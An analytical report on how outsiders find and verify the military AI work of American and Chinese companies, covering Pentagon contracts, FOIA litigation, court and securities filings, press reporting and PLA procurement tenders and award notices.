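# Finding Out and Verifying What AI Companies Do for Rival Militaries

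## What counts as a military AI relationship, and how outsiders learn of it

Armed forces in many countries now use AI from commercial companies. A military AI relationship is any arrangement by which a company's AI models, engineers, computing or data serve an armed force, directly or through another supplier. Governments announce some of these relationships, keep others secret and describe most of the rest only in outline, so what outsiders can learn depends heavily on which country the company works in.

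OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, is among the easier companies to look up. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's AI office announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A version of the contract signed in February 2026 lets the military use the company's services across its classified networks. That version became public through a lawsuit, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), but the government had blacked out the whole passage on the special "mission models" that OpenAI is to test and refine.

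There is less evidence about Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers. In October 2024, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a notice seeking to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS on a US congressional inquiry. The inquiry also found that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. Two House committees concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

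### Kinds of relationship

The OpenAI papers document a direct contract, in which an armed force pays the maker of a model. Nothing the committees published about Zhipu documents such a contract. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes agreements under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build prototypes for uses running from "warfighting" to logistics. Wording that broad shows that a relationship exists but reveals little about what the software does. The $200 million is a ceiling on spending, and OpenAI may have received much less.

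Much military AI reaches its users through an intermediary, such as a cloud provider, which rents out computing and the models that run on it, or an integrator, which builds other firms' components into a finished system. When CDAO announced the direct contracts, it also mentioned that American commands were already getting AI models through an Army workspace built on software from Ask Sage, and inside data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a case that a search for OpenAI's own contracts could easily miss. Applied Intuition, which writes software for autonomous vehicles, led a successful entry in a $100 million Department of Defense contest for controlling drone swarms, and it plans to use OpenAI's model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions.

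Integrators also matter in China. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, looked at six months of PLA procurement documents and found dozens that asked for tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Private firms had won most of the contracts to build such tools. One of the biggest PLA contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company whose machines run mainly on Huawei processors. A single military purchase can therefore involve products from three companies, but only the company that signed the contract is certain to have dealt with the military.

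In joint research, company scientists and military scientists work on the same problem, and outsiders usually learn of it from a shared byline, patent or grant. Research that only uses a company's product is easily mistaken for joint research. For example, Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 that uses DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms, according to a Reuters review carried by The Jerusalem Post. This would be joint research only if DeepSeek's own employees had taken part.

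Seconded engineers are company employees who work temporarily inside or alongside a military unit. They may matter more than the licence, since they adapt a general model to a particular military task. They also leave few records of their own, because their work usually falls under a contract for something else. The papers Biddle obtained are unusual in setting out such terms. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher he interviewed, read them as having engineers work "in lockstep" with the department. Help during an exercise is a looser form of the same arrangement. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's assistance in November 2026.

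Investment is harder to classify. A state fund that buys a stake in an AI company gains influence over it, but the company need not do anything for the armed forces in return. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the congressional inquiry with the House select committee on China, found that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders were helping leading Chinese developers carry heavy losses. That support could be purely industrial policy. The Chinese cybersecurity firm KnownSec is a stronger case because its contracts establish a military relationship, which its state-linked shareholding helps to explain. According to WireScreen, which sells data on the ownership of Chinese companies, KnownSec has state-linked capital and a wholly owned subsidiary that has won dozens of contracts with PLA cyber units.

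### Military use of downloadable models

Finally, an armed force can use a company's model without the company's involvement. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Zhipu all publish models this way. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project in which four Chinese model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, had to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. The PLA could run the models this way without anyone at DeepSeek or Alibaba knowing. Any military AI relationship in such a case is between the armed force and whoever installs the model.

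Military use of a model is weak evidence about what its maker does. A fact supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The PLA can download DeepSeek's model whether or not the company works with the army, so a notice in which the PLA asks for DeepSeek is nearly as likely in either case. The notice may show what the PLA wants, but it should barely change anyone's estimate of what DeepSeek does.

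A military's use of a model is weak evidence that the developer works for that military, as the use of American models shows. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, alongside models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Reuters found in more than 80 papers and patents that Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). It would be absurd to infer from this that Meta or Anthropic works for the PLA. In a civilian case, Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.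 There may be other grounds for suspecting Alibaba more than Meta, such as the Chinese state's power over a company based in China, but the fact that the PLA downloaded Alibaba's models adds little to them.

Some official statements skip this step. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. Procurement notices cannot establish that a company helped willingly. That would take evidence of the company's own conduct, such as a support contract, a version made to order, engineers on site, or meetings. The reported visits to Zhipu's headquarters are thin evidence, but they are of this type, so they deserve more attention than another dozen notices naming GLM.

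A government's policy of recruiting civilian suppliers gives an investigator a reason to look for a military relationship, but doesn't prove that a particular company has one. China's policy, military-civil fusion, aims to draw civilian companies and universities into military modernisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied PLA award notices (published records naming the winners of military contracts) from 2023 and 2024. Firms reporting no state ownership made up close to three-quarters of the repeat suppliers of AI-related goods and services, but state-owned groups and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still led the field. It was unclear whether the policy had brought the newcomers in. The United States also seeks commercial suppliers, and CDAO calls its own approach "commercial-first".

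### Three routes to visibility

Visibility is the share of real military AI relationships that a careful outsider could find. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no outsider knows how many relationships exist. Outsiders learn of them in three ways: disclosure, exposure and outside observation.

Disclosure is information that a government or company publishes by duty or choice. Examples include the July 2025 announcement and the department's decision in August 2026 to approve an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The PLA also discloses information, since it has to tell bidders what it wants to buy. The two countries differ in outsiders' power to ask for more. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request federal records and sue if the government refuses. Outsiders have no comparable claim on the PLA's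 files, and Reuters noted that how China's newest weapons systems work, and how widely the PLA has deployed them, are state secrets.

Legislatures can widen disclosure by attaching reporting requirements to the funds they approve, but this has clear limits in the United States. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Department of Defense's intelligence bodies may classify some or all of their AI spending, that the military's inventories of AI systems are secret, and that Congress often does not receive even basic facts about what the military is adopting. American contract records therefore omit an unknown part of American military AI, probably including some of the most sensitive work.

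Exposure is information that comes out without the holder's consent, through the press, leaks, employees or lawsuits. A record requested under FOIA counts as disclosure if the ministry hands it over on request, and as exposure if the ministry releases it only after the requester goes to court. Biddle and his colleagues at The Intercept, an American news outlet, sued and got more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

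What followed gives a fair idea of how much an outsider can learn through courts and a free press. One document described models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a military request. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days afterwards that it was not the final version. OpenAI said that it had rejected the clause and that the signed agreement did not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date. The public therefore knows that the department wanted such models and that both parties deny agreeing to the phrase, but it cannot check the denials against the signed contract.

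Employees are often the only people outside government who know how a company's model behaves in military use. Laws that protect them from dismissal or prosecution make speaking less risky, though they help much less when the information is classified. Information also gets out where these protections are weak. In November 2025 somebody leaked more than 12,000 internal KnownSec files, and WireScreen combined them with ownership and procurement records to trace the firm's work for the PLA. A leak like that can reveal more about one company than years of official notices, but outsiders have no procedure for getting similar files from another company.

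A legislature can also reveal these relationships by using its power to demand records, though that power reaches mainly domestic companies. To investigate Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and the coding-software company Anysphere, all American.

Outside observation covers whatever a foreign government or researcher can learn without the holder's help, from satellites, trade data or intelligence. Secrecy laws do little to stop satellites from photographing a new data centre and the power lines that feed it, but the pictures cannot show which model runs inside or for whom. Trade data also have gaps. Reuters found 35 patent applications in which academics at a PLA university and at other defence-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips. It could not determine whether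 the chips had reached China before Washington banned their export in 2022, and Nvidia said it cannot track individual resales of its older products.

Intelligence can answer questions that pictures and customs records cannot, but the public gets it second-hand. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so other readers cannot check all the evidence. Their chairmen were also arguing for wider restrictions on Chinese models, which makes it more important to see that evidence, though it is no reason to dismiss the findings. A legislature can still press its government to publish what it knows about a rival, and a free press can question what is published or buy its own satellite pictures.

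### Transparency, monitoring and verification

If the United States and China had promised each other to keep commercial language models out of military command systems, some of the evidence for testing that promise would already exist. In a January 2026 notice described by IANS, the PLA asked for servers to equip an "intelligent command information system". The servers had to be suitable for "development work" with two commercial models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

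The PLA provided some transparency, meaning openness by the state whose conduct is in question, when it published that notice. No treaty was in force, and the PLA presumably did not intend to reassure anyone. An American analyst is monitoring, which means collecting information about what another state does, when he saves the notice, looks for the award that should follow it, and compares both with satellite pictures or intercepted messages. Monitoring is possible without transparency, but it takes more effort and gives less certain results.

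Verification means using monitoring to judge whether a state is keeping a specific commitment. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* says this judgement is made at the political level, and the example shows why. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether asking for servers is a breach or only a sign of intent, and whether "development work" means writing software for a command system or running language models inside one. More data might show whether anybody delivered the servers, but if the two governments had left the promise vague, they would still argue about what it meant, even with perfect monitoring.

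A Chinese official would have an easier time testing the same promise. The Department of Defense has announced that the Maven Smart System contains AI models, and Toh and Ayoub describe that system as central to American plans for command and control. The United States, as the more open side, would have supplied much of the evidence against itself, while China's conduct would still have to be inferred from a list of what it wanted to buy. Treaties can correct this imbalance by obliging both sides to be open. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons did so with a monitoring and verification regime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the regime was meant to build confidence in compliance and to provide transparency and cooperation.

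Nothing of the kind yet covers the work that AI companies do for armed forces, which leaves two practical questions. The first, about competition, is whether a country gains or loses when its companies' military work is easier to find. It could lose because rivals learn from what comes out and critics can obstruct the work, or gain because faults come to light sooner and allies have more reason to trust it. The second, about arms control, is which promises about military AI the two sides could check with what they can already see of each other, and how much inspection they would have to accept to check the rest.

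## Tracing an American company's military work

American law gives researchers several sources on a company's military work, but none is complete. The contracts that the Department of Defense signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, worth up to $200 million apiece, show fairly well what each source can supply. The public learned the companies' names and the price ceiling within days. Contract terms took eight to fourteen months to come out, and some are still secret.

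### Contract announcements

In 2025 the department's procurement rules required it to announce contracts worth $7.5 million or more on the day of the award. It posts them in a daily list that typically gives the company, the value, the place of work and the expected completion date. Officials may leave out a contract if publicity would compromise national security. The rules do not cover subcontracts, so a company that sells its model through a cloud provider or an integrator can do substantial military work without appearing on the list.

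The department's AI office, CDAO, announced the four AI contracts in a separate press release. It named the companies and the contract ceiling, and said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" (software in which a model carries out a multi-step task) for "a variety of mission areas". It gave no contract terms.

DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that an official, when asked, would not say whether the department had tested the models before awarding the contracts, or whether it had yet ordered anything under them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the department's earlier AI centre, thought the official could have said much more about testing without revealing anything sensitive. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the values learned in training, because the government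 could do far more with those than with ordinary access. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not reply.

### Spending databases and the AI inventory

A contract's ceiling is a poor guide to the size of a relationship, so it helps to check spending records. USAspending.gov, a public website that Congress ordered in 2006, lists federal awards with the sums the government has committed so far. A contract with a $200 million ceiling and $2 million committed is small, at least for now. The department's entries appear about 90 days late, to stop rivals from inferring the pace of operations from purchases, and they omit classified information.

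Whether the four contracts appear on USAspending.gov depends partly on their legal form, which published accounts describe differently. DefenseScoop calls them indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, an ordinary kind of procurement in which the department places orders as needs arise and each order should leave an entry. The contract papers that Biddle and his colleagues later obtained describe agreements to build prototypes. The department usually buys prototypes through an "other transaction", a form of agreement that Congress exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies put off by them. The 2006 law lists grants, loans, contracts and orders among the awards that agencies must report, but it does not mention other transactions. Finding no record on USAspending.gov is therefore weak evidence that a company has no prototype agreement. The government's central procurement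 records, which are also open to the public, are a better place to look because the department enters many of its other transactions there.

Subcontracts are harder to find. A company with a federal contract must report each subcontract it awards directly above a threshold ($30,000 in mid-2025) by the end of the month after the award. It does not have to report what its subcontractors buy from others, or standing supplier agreements that serve many contracts at once, which could easily include an integrator's general licence for a commercial AI model. Applied Intuition's plan to use an OpenAI model in its drone-swarm software became known through press reports, and a search of subcontract records might never have found it.

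The federal government's AI inventories are useless for tracing a company's military work. Since 2020 the government has required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The White House budget office, which runs the process, exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. A researcher can look up which AI tools the Department of Veterans Affairs uses, but the armed forces publish no equivalent.

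### FOIA requests and suits

The department holds the contracts themselves, and FOIA is the main way to get them. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, but agencies with long queues often miss this deadline. The requester may then sue, and the government must answer the complaint within 30 days. No statute fixes a date for handing over the documents, however, and judges usually leave the two sides to agree on a schedule, which can run for months or years.

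Officials may withhold properly classified information, confidential commercial information, internal deliberations and anything that another statute protects. The commercial exemption has been broad since 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled that it covers information a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies also normally let the company object before they release its information, which adds to the delay. The department may also refuse, for five years, to release the proposals, business plans and confidential technical information that a company submitted to win a prototype agreement. That protection does not cover the signed agreement, so a requester does better to ask for the agreement than for the whole file.

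The Intercept did roughly that, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September 2026, fourteen months after the press release, its lawsuit had produced the 400-odd redacted pages.

CDAO had said that the contracts would help the companies "understand" national security needs, and the pages show how. According to Biddle, all four agreements contain a two-way information-sharing clause. The companies could receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. They would advise on those plans and brief officials on how their models were performing and where the technology was heading. Google was also to report on how adversaries of the United States use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join the department in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis, and would forecast the risks of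 their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that this forecasting is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The clauses show that the companies were advising the department on AI strategy as well as selling it software, which nobody could have learned from a spending database.

The pages get less informative as the work gets more sensitive. Later versions of the contracts added new deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The only document The Intercept had received on the move to classified networks was OpenAI's, dated 27 February 2026. It says that OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run military operations. A section headed "System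 Oversight" is entirely redacted. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had yet to produce the equivalent papers for those companies, so its absence doesn't show that they accepted less oversight or more freedom for the military.

The government did not black out the clause on "minimal refusal rates" in the document that a government lawyer first confirmed as final and then disowned. The Intercept says the document is an updated contract labelled P00003. OpenAI says it is a draft from before the department dropped the phrase. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'".

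The papers neither confirm nor refute this. Both sides signed a separate sheet, dated 6 February 2026, agreeing to an expanded P00003. This counts against OpenAI's account if they agreed to the text The Intercept received, but fits it if they agreed to a corrected text with the same label. Successive drafts of a contract often share a label. The department's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would be true even if the parties had signed a contract containing it and later replaced that contract. OpenAI's statement rules out any such earlier contract. Another official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised to explain how it had passed the department's FOIA officers and lawyers, but stopped replying.

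OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the department could prove it by releasing the signed P00003 with that passage legible. If the document was a draft, the public learned of the department's request only because officials released the draft by mistake.

### Court filings

A term of these contracts came out through a lawsuit before any came out through FOIA. A company that sues the government has to describe their dealings in its complaint, which normally becomes public as soon as the court puts it on the online docket. But judges can seal passages that contain trade secrets. The government can also keep classified evidence out of open court, and in extreme cases can ask a judge to dismiss a claim because hearing it would reveal state secrets.

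Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the complaint, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon had accepted limits on using Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CDAO's press release did not mention these limits, which became public six months before The Intercept published the contract papers.

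A complaint gives one side's account and is written to win the case. This one is easy to believe about the limits, because the whole dispute was over the department's wish to remove them, and it would hardly have fought to remove terms that did not exist. Selection is a larger problem. A company sues its customer only when the relationship has broken down, so court records mostly cover contracts that failed and contain very little about suppliers who get on well with the department.

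### Congress

Members of Congress can ask about any contract, and they often publish their letters, but the letters have no legal force. Compelling a company or a ministry to answer takes a subpoena from a committee, which in practice the majority party controls.

On 23 March 2026 Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to request the full contract language that the department had offered to OpenAI and Anthropic, and to ask whether both had received the same offer. She wanted answers by 6 April, unclassified as far as possible. Two days after her letter, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues wrote to several companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Amazon's cloud business. Their nine questions, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published, included which models each company had supplied, on which computer systems and at what level of classification, and whether any contract limited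 a company's freedom to tell Congress about unlawful use. The senators offered to take the first answer by classified courier, so the public might have learned nothing even from a full reply.

The letters' wording and footnotes are more useful than any answers the letters might bring. Warner and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI had "reportedly" agreed to let the military use its model for any lawful purpose. Warren's footnotes cite newspapers, the Anthropic complaint, and a blog post in which OpenAI quoted parts of its own agreement. Senators overseeing the department were using much the same material as everyone else to work out what the contracts said.

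Her footnotes also lead to published policy and to the company's own selective disclosures, which a researcher could otherwise miss. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth announced that the department would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. If officials have followed the memo, a researcher can assume that any later AI contract includes this term, even if the contract is wholly secret. OpenAI's blog post quoted a clause saying that its system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Warren's letter repeats a critic's point that the word "intentionally" leaves room for data collected incidentally, such as commercial data the government has bought. The rest of the contract may also qualify the clauses a company chooses to publish.

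The law also requires some reports to Congress, but one of these requirements didn't cover the four contracts. In 2025 the department had to notify the defence committees 30 days before entering a prototype agreement only if it expected the project to cost more than $500 million. The four companies' agreements could together come to $800 million, but each was well below the threshold. Where the law does require a report, the department can often submit all or part of it in classified form.

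### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describing its business, main risks and important contracts. Once listed, it must report every quarter. Companies must include what a reasonable investor would care about. The filings are therefore a good source on companies that depend on military work but a poor one on very large companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, has so much revenue that it doesn't need to mention a contract capped at $200 million. The SEC's rules also let companies leave out classified information and black out confidential contract terms that would not matter to investors.

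Anthropic's registration statement has been public since 26 October 2026. The company announced in June that it had submitted a draft confidentially, as the rules allow. Reuters saw the prospectus, the part written for investors, before it was public, and Business Standard carried the Reuters report on 2 October as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

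The passages on military work that reporters have quoted are about money and reputation. Anthropic told investors that the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, that the department had designated it a supply-chain risk, and that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. It also warned that the government's view of the company could change again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Investors can learn from these passages that having a military customer is risky, but the passages don't show what the armed forces did with Claude.

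Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies write prospectuses carefully, and Anthropic's factual claims in one deserve more trust than those in a press release. The SEC does not vouch for these claims, however, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

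A statement that Anthropic published during the dispute is more helpful on the history of the relationship. Keen to show its loyalty, Anthropic said that it had supported the American military since June 2024 and had been the first developer of the most advanced models to put them on the government's classified networks. The relationship was therefore more than a year old when CDAO announced the July 2025 contract. Anyone who dated the relationship from the press release would probably have missed whatever earlier arrangement put Claude on those networks.

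### The press

All these records describe what the military may do with a model, so the public depends on journalists to learn what it has done. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (March 2026) reported that the military had used Anthropic's models in operations in Venezuela and Iran. According to Biddle, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American command in the Middle East used them in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", after Hegseth had announced his ban. The Washington Post carried a similar account.

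Reports like these usually rest on unnamed officials, so readers cannot tell whether two newspapers have two sources or the same one. The company may also be unable to confirm a report. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used its tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer is hard to check but believable, because a supplier does not necessarily see what a customer does on a classified network. A company's failure to confirm a use is therefore weak evidence that the use did not happen.

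The department has made this kind of reporting harder. In October 2025 it told journalists to sign new rules under which they could lose their Pentagon passes for seeking information that officials had not authorised for release. Most large news organisations refused and gave up their passes. The New York Times challenged the restrictions in court, and by the summer of 2026 the dispute had come to include a rule requiring reporters to have a government escort whenever they are in the building.

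A district judge blocked the escort rule, but on 16 July 2026 a federal appeals court let the department enforce it again while the appeal went ahead. The vote was two to one, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*. The ruling was less final than headlines suggested. It paused a preliminary injunction, which is itself a temporary order, as Law360's *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule* explains. The newspaper called the decision interim and welcomed the court's agreement to hear the full appeal quickly, according to Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*.

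How much the restrictions hide is a matter of judgement, but they probably hinder reporting most where there are few written records. Almost everything the public knows about the terms of the four contracts came from a press release, emailed questions, a lawsuit, a FOIA suit and the companies themselves, none of which requires a Pentagon pass. Reports of what the military did with Claude in Iran depend on officials who are willing to talk, and escorting reporters makes it easier for the department to notice who is talking to whom.

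Outsiders know far more about the original agreements than they did in July 2025. But the companies have since put their models on classified networks, and for that work the government has released one heavily redacted contract and no account of how it uses the models.

### Employees

Employees were once a strong check on military work. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images, and the company dropped its bid to renew the contract. Fortune (2026) reports that Google has since quietly rebuilt its ties with the military, and that the Pentagon announced in December 2025 that it would deploy Google's Gemini models.

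A revolt like that is less likely to start with today's most sensitive work, because fewer employees can see it. The engineers whom OpenAI may post to military commands need security clearances for classified work and risk prosecution if they disclose it. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors from reprisal when they report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but not when they go to a newspaper.

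Engineers with security clearances may not be free to tell even their own employer. Warner and his colleagues asked each company whether these engineers had any procedure for reporting misuse of its models to senior managers who lack clearances, and asked for documents to prove it.

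## Tracing a Chinese company's military work

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that iFlytek Digital, a company in Hefei, eastern China, won 20 military contracts for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024. One was for a speech-processing and translation system and another for software to support decisions. The PLA had published the awards itself. Its procurement website, where Chinese suppliers look for contracts, is the best place for a foreign researcher to start. Other sources mostly help with what the notices leave out, such as who owns the winning company.

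### Why the PLA publishes what it buys

For decades the PLA bought most of its equipment from a few state-owned defence groups, often without inviting rival bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that these groups have struggled to develop AI tools, so the PLA now also looks to commercial companies. Companies that have never worked for the PLA have no contacts there to tell them about coming contracts, so the PLA has to advertise if it wants their bids. Probasco and colleagues think this is at least part of why the PLA's tenders (its published requests for bids) are so specific, even on subjects as sensitive as space warfare and hacking.

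Companies have reasons to bid even when the sums are small. Registered military suppliers can get government subsidies and a better reputation, and a company that does well on a public contract may be able to compete for others that the PLA does not advertise. A company's public contracts may therefore be only the start of its relationship with the PLA, and outsiders may never see the rest.

Publishing the results also makes contracts harder to rig. An award notice usually lists up to three of the bidders, so a losing company can see who beat it, and an investigator can notice when the same companies keep bidding against each other. The PLA has good reason to want this. Its Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, banned 116 suppliers and 74 bid evaluators after a corruption investigation covering nine years, as Wei reported in *PLA Rocket Force bans nearly 200 suppliers,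 evaluators after corruption investigation*.

Since the notices serve these purposes inside China, most of them are probably genuine. The PLA could plant a few false tenders to mislead foreign readers, but real companies would bid on them, and doing this often would drive away the suppliers the PLA is trying to attract. Omission is a bigger problem, because the PLA shows classified requirements only to suppliers with the right clearance, and outsiders cannot tell how many of these requirements there are.

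### Award notices

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They believe no other public study has used a larger set. The buyer was the PLA in most cases and a state-owned defence company in the rest.

To find the notices, they first searched for Chinese keywords such as "machine learning" and "swarm". They then sorted the results with a longer list of keywords and, separately, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which checked each purchase against their definition of AI-related. When the two methods gave different results, a person decided. The model also extracted the price, the winner and the other bidders from each notice, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

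Their broad definition includes drones, specialised chips, data labelling and anything else that "may involve" AI. Chengdu JOUAV Automation, for example, won 12 contracts in the dataset, mostly for drones and related equipment. The total therefore covers AI-related purchases in general, only some of which involved anything like a commercial language model.

The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. The researchers used company websites and business registers to look more closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. If a subsidiary named its parent company, they credited its contracts to the parent. Only 2,090 of the notices gave a price. Those contracts averaged about $256,000 and totalled $535.5 million, a tiny amount beside China's military budget, which outside estimates put at several hundred billion dollars a year. The US Department of Defense's daily contract list, which covers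 contracts worth $7.5 million or more, would leave out nearly all contracts like these, though many would appear on USAspending.gov.

Of the 338 repeat winners, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But among contracts with a published price, the state-owned companies won $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the companies reporting no state ownership. The state-owned companies' average contract was more than four times as large. The biggest winner among them, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts.

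The figure of 764 leaves out more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. The researchers did not classify these by ownership. Many are probably small private firms, in which case the private share of all the contracts could be higher than the study suggests.

But a company that reports no state ownership may still have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in this group, took large investments from two provincial-level governments, and its founder had been a deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute. It sold the Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. Their finding is good evidence that the PLA buys from many newer and smaller companies, but weaker evidence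 that those companies are independent.

The dataset also lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so the researchers compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent (the study reports 16 percent, which does not match its counts). The PLA may have bought more AI or published more of what it bought, and it is impossible to tell which from the notices alone.

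The data also exclude classified contracts. The researchers say their count almost certainly underestimates what the Chinese defence sector buys, and they do not claim that the public contracts are typical of the rest. A company missing from the award notices may have no military contracts, or only secret ones.

The win rates in the notices are poor evidence of whether private firms now compete on equal terms with state-owned ones. Companies reporting no state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts on which they appeared as bidders, almost the same as the 63 percent for state-owned companies. But the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so a private firm that always came fifth would never appear as a loser.

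Contract notices vary in how much detail they contain. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Chinese officials often write "a certain" in place of a sensitive name, so this notice shows the supplier and the price but not the purpose. The title of a contract won by Tsinghua University is more informative, describing software for generating virtual targets for drones.

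Even a vague notice can reveal an unexpected supplier. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work will help the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts in CSET's data, 14 were rated medium or low, and eight were not on the institute's list. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

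### Tenders

An award notice mainly shows who won and at what price. The tender that came before it describes what the PLA wanted, often in detail. Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from the same two years, focusing on those for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to make deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings) from a library of material in at least ten languages. A third was for guarding military sites with more than 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones. A researcher who can match a tender to its award notice by project title can learn which company agreed to build the system and what the PLA expected it to do.

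Tenders also give budgets and deadlines, which help a reader judge how serious a project is. Most of the budgets were relatively small, and the PLA often wanted the work finished within three to six months. The researchers found no tenders for major weapons systems. They think many of the projects were prototypes and that the PLA may not have expected all of them to succeed. A company that wins such a contract has a relationship with the military, but it may have delivered only a trial version that no unit ever used. The tenders don't show which systems worked or which the PLA adopted.

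One purchase can account for several of the 9,000 tender documents, because the collection includes early announcements of what the PLA planned to buy as well as formal invitations to bid. Some awards may also have gone unpublished. The lower count of 2,857 awards therefore does not show that most tenders failed.

Translation is another source of error. Several of the space tenders used the Chinese word *mubiao*, which can mean either a target for a weapon or an object for a sensor to detect. The researchers note this ambiguity, and they checked the original Chinese for the documents they analysed. A reader who relies on machine translation could easily read a request for satellite tracking as a plan to shoot satellites down.

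Other people cannot easily check these findings because the tenders are no longer online and CSET did not cite individual documents, given their sensitivity. CSET does invite readers with questions to get in touch. Anyone who finds an important notice should save a full copy the same day, with the web address and date, and if possible save another copy in a public web archive.

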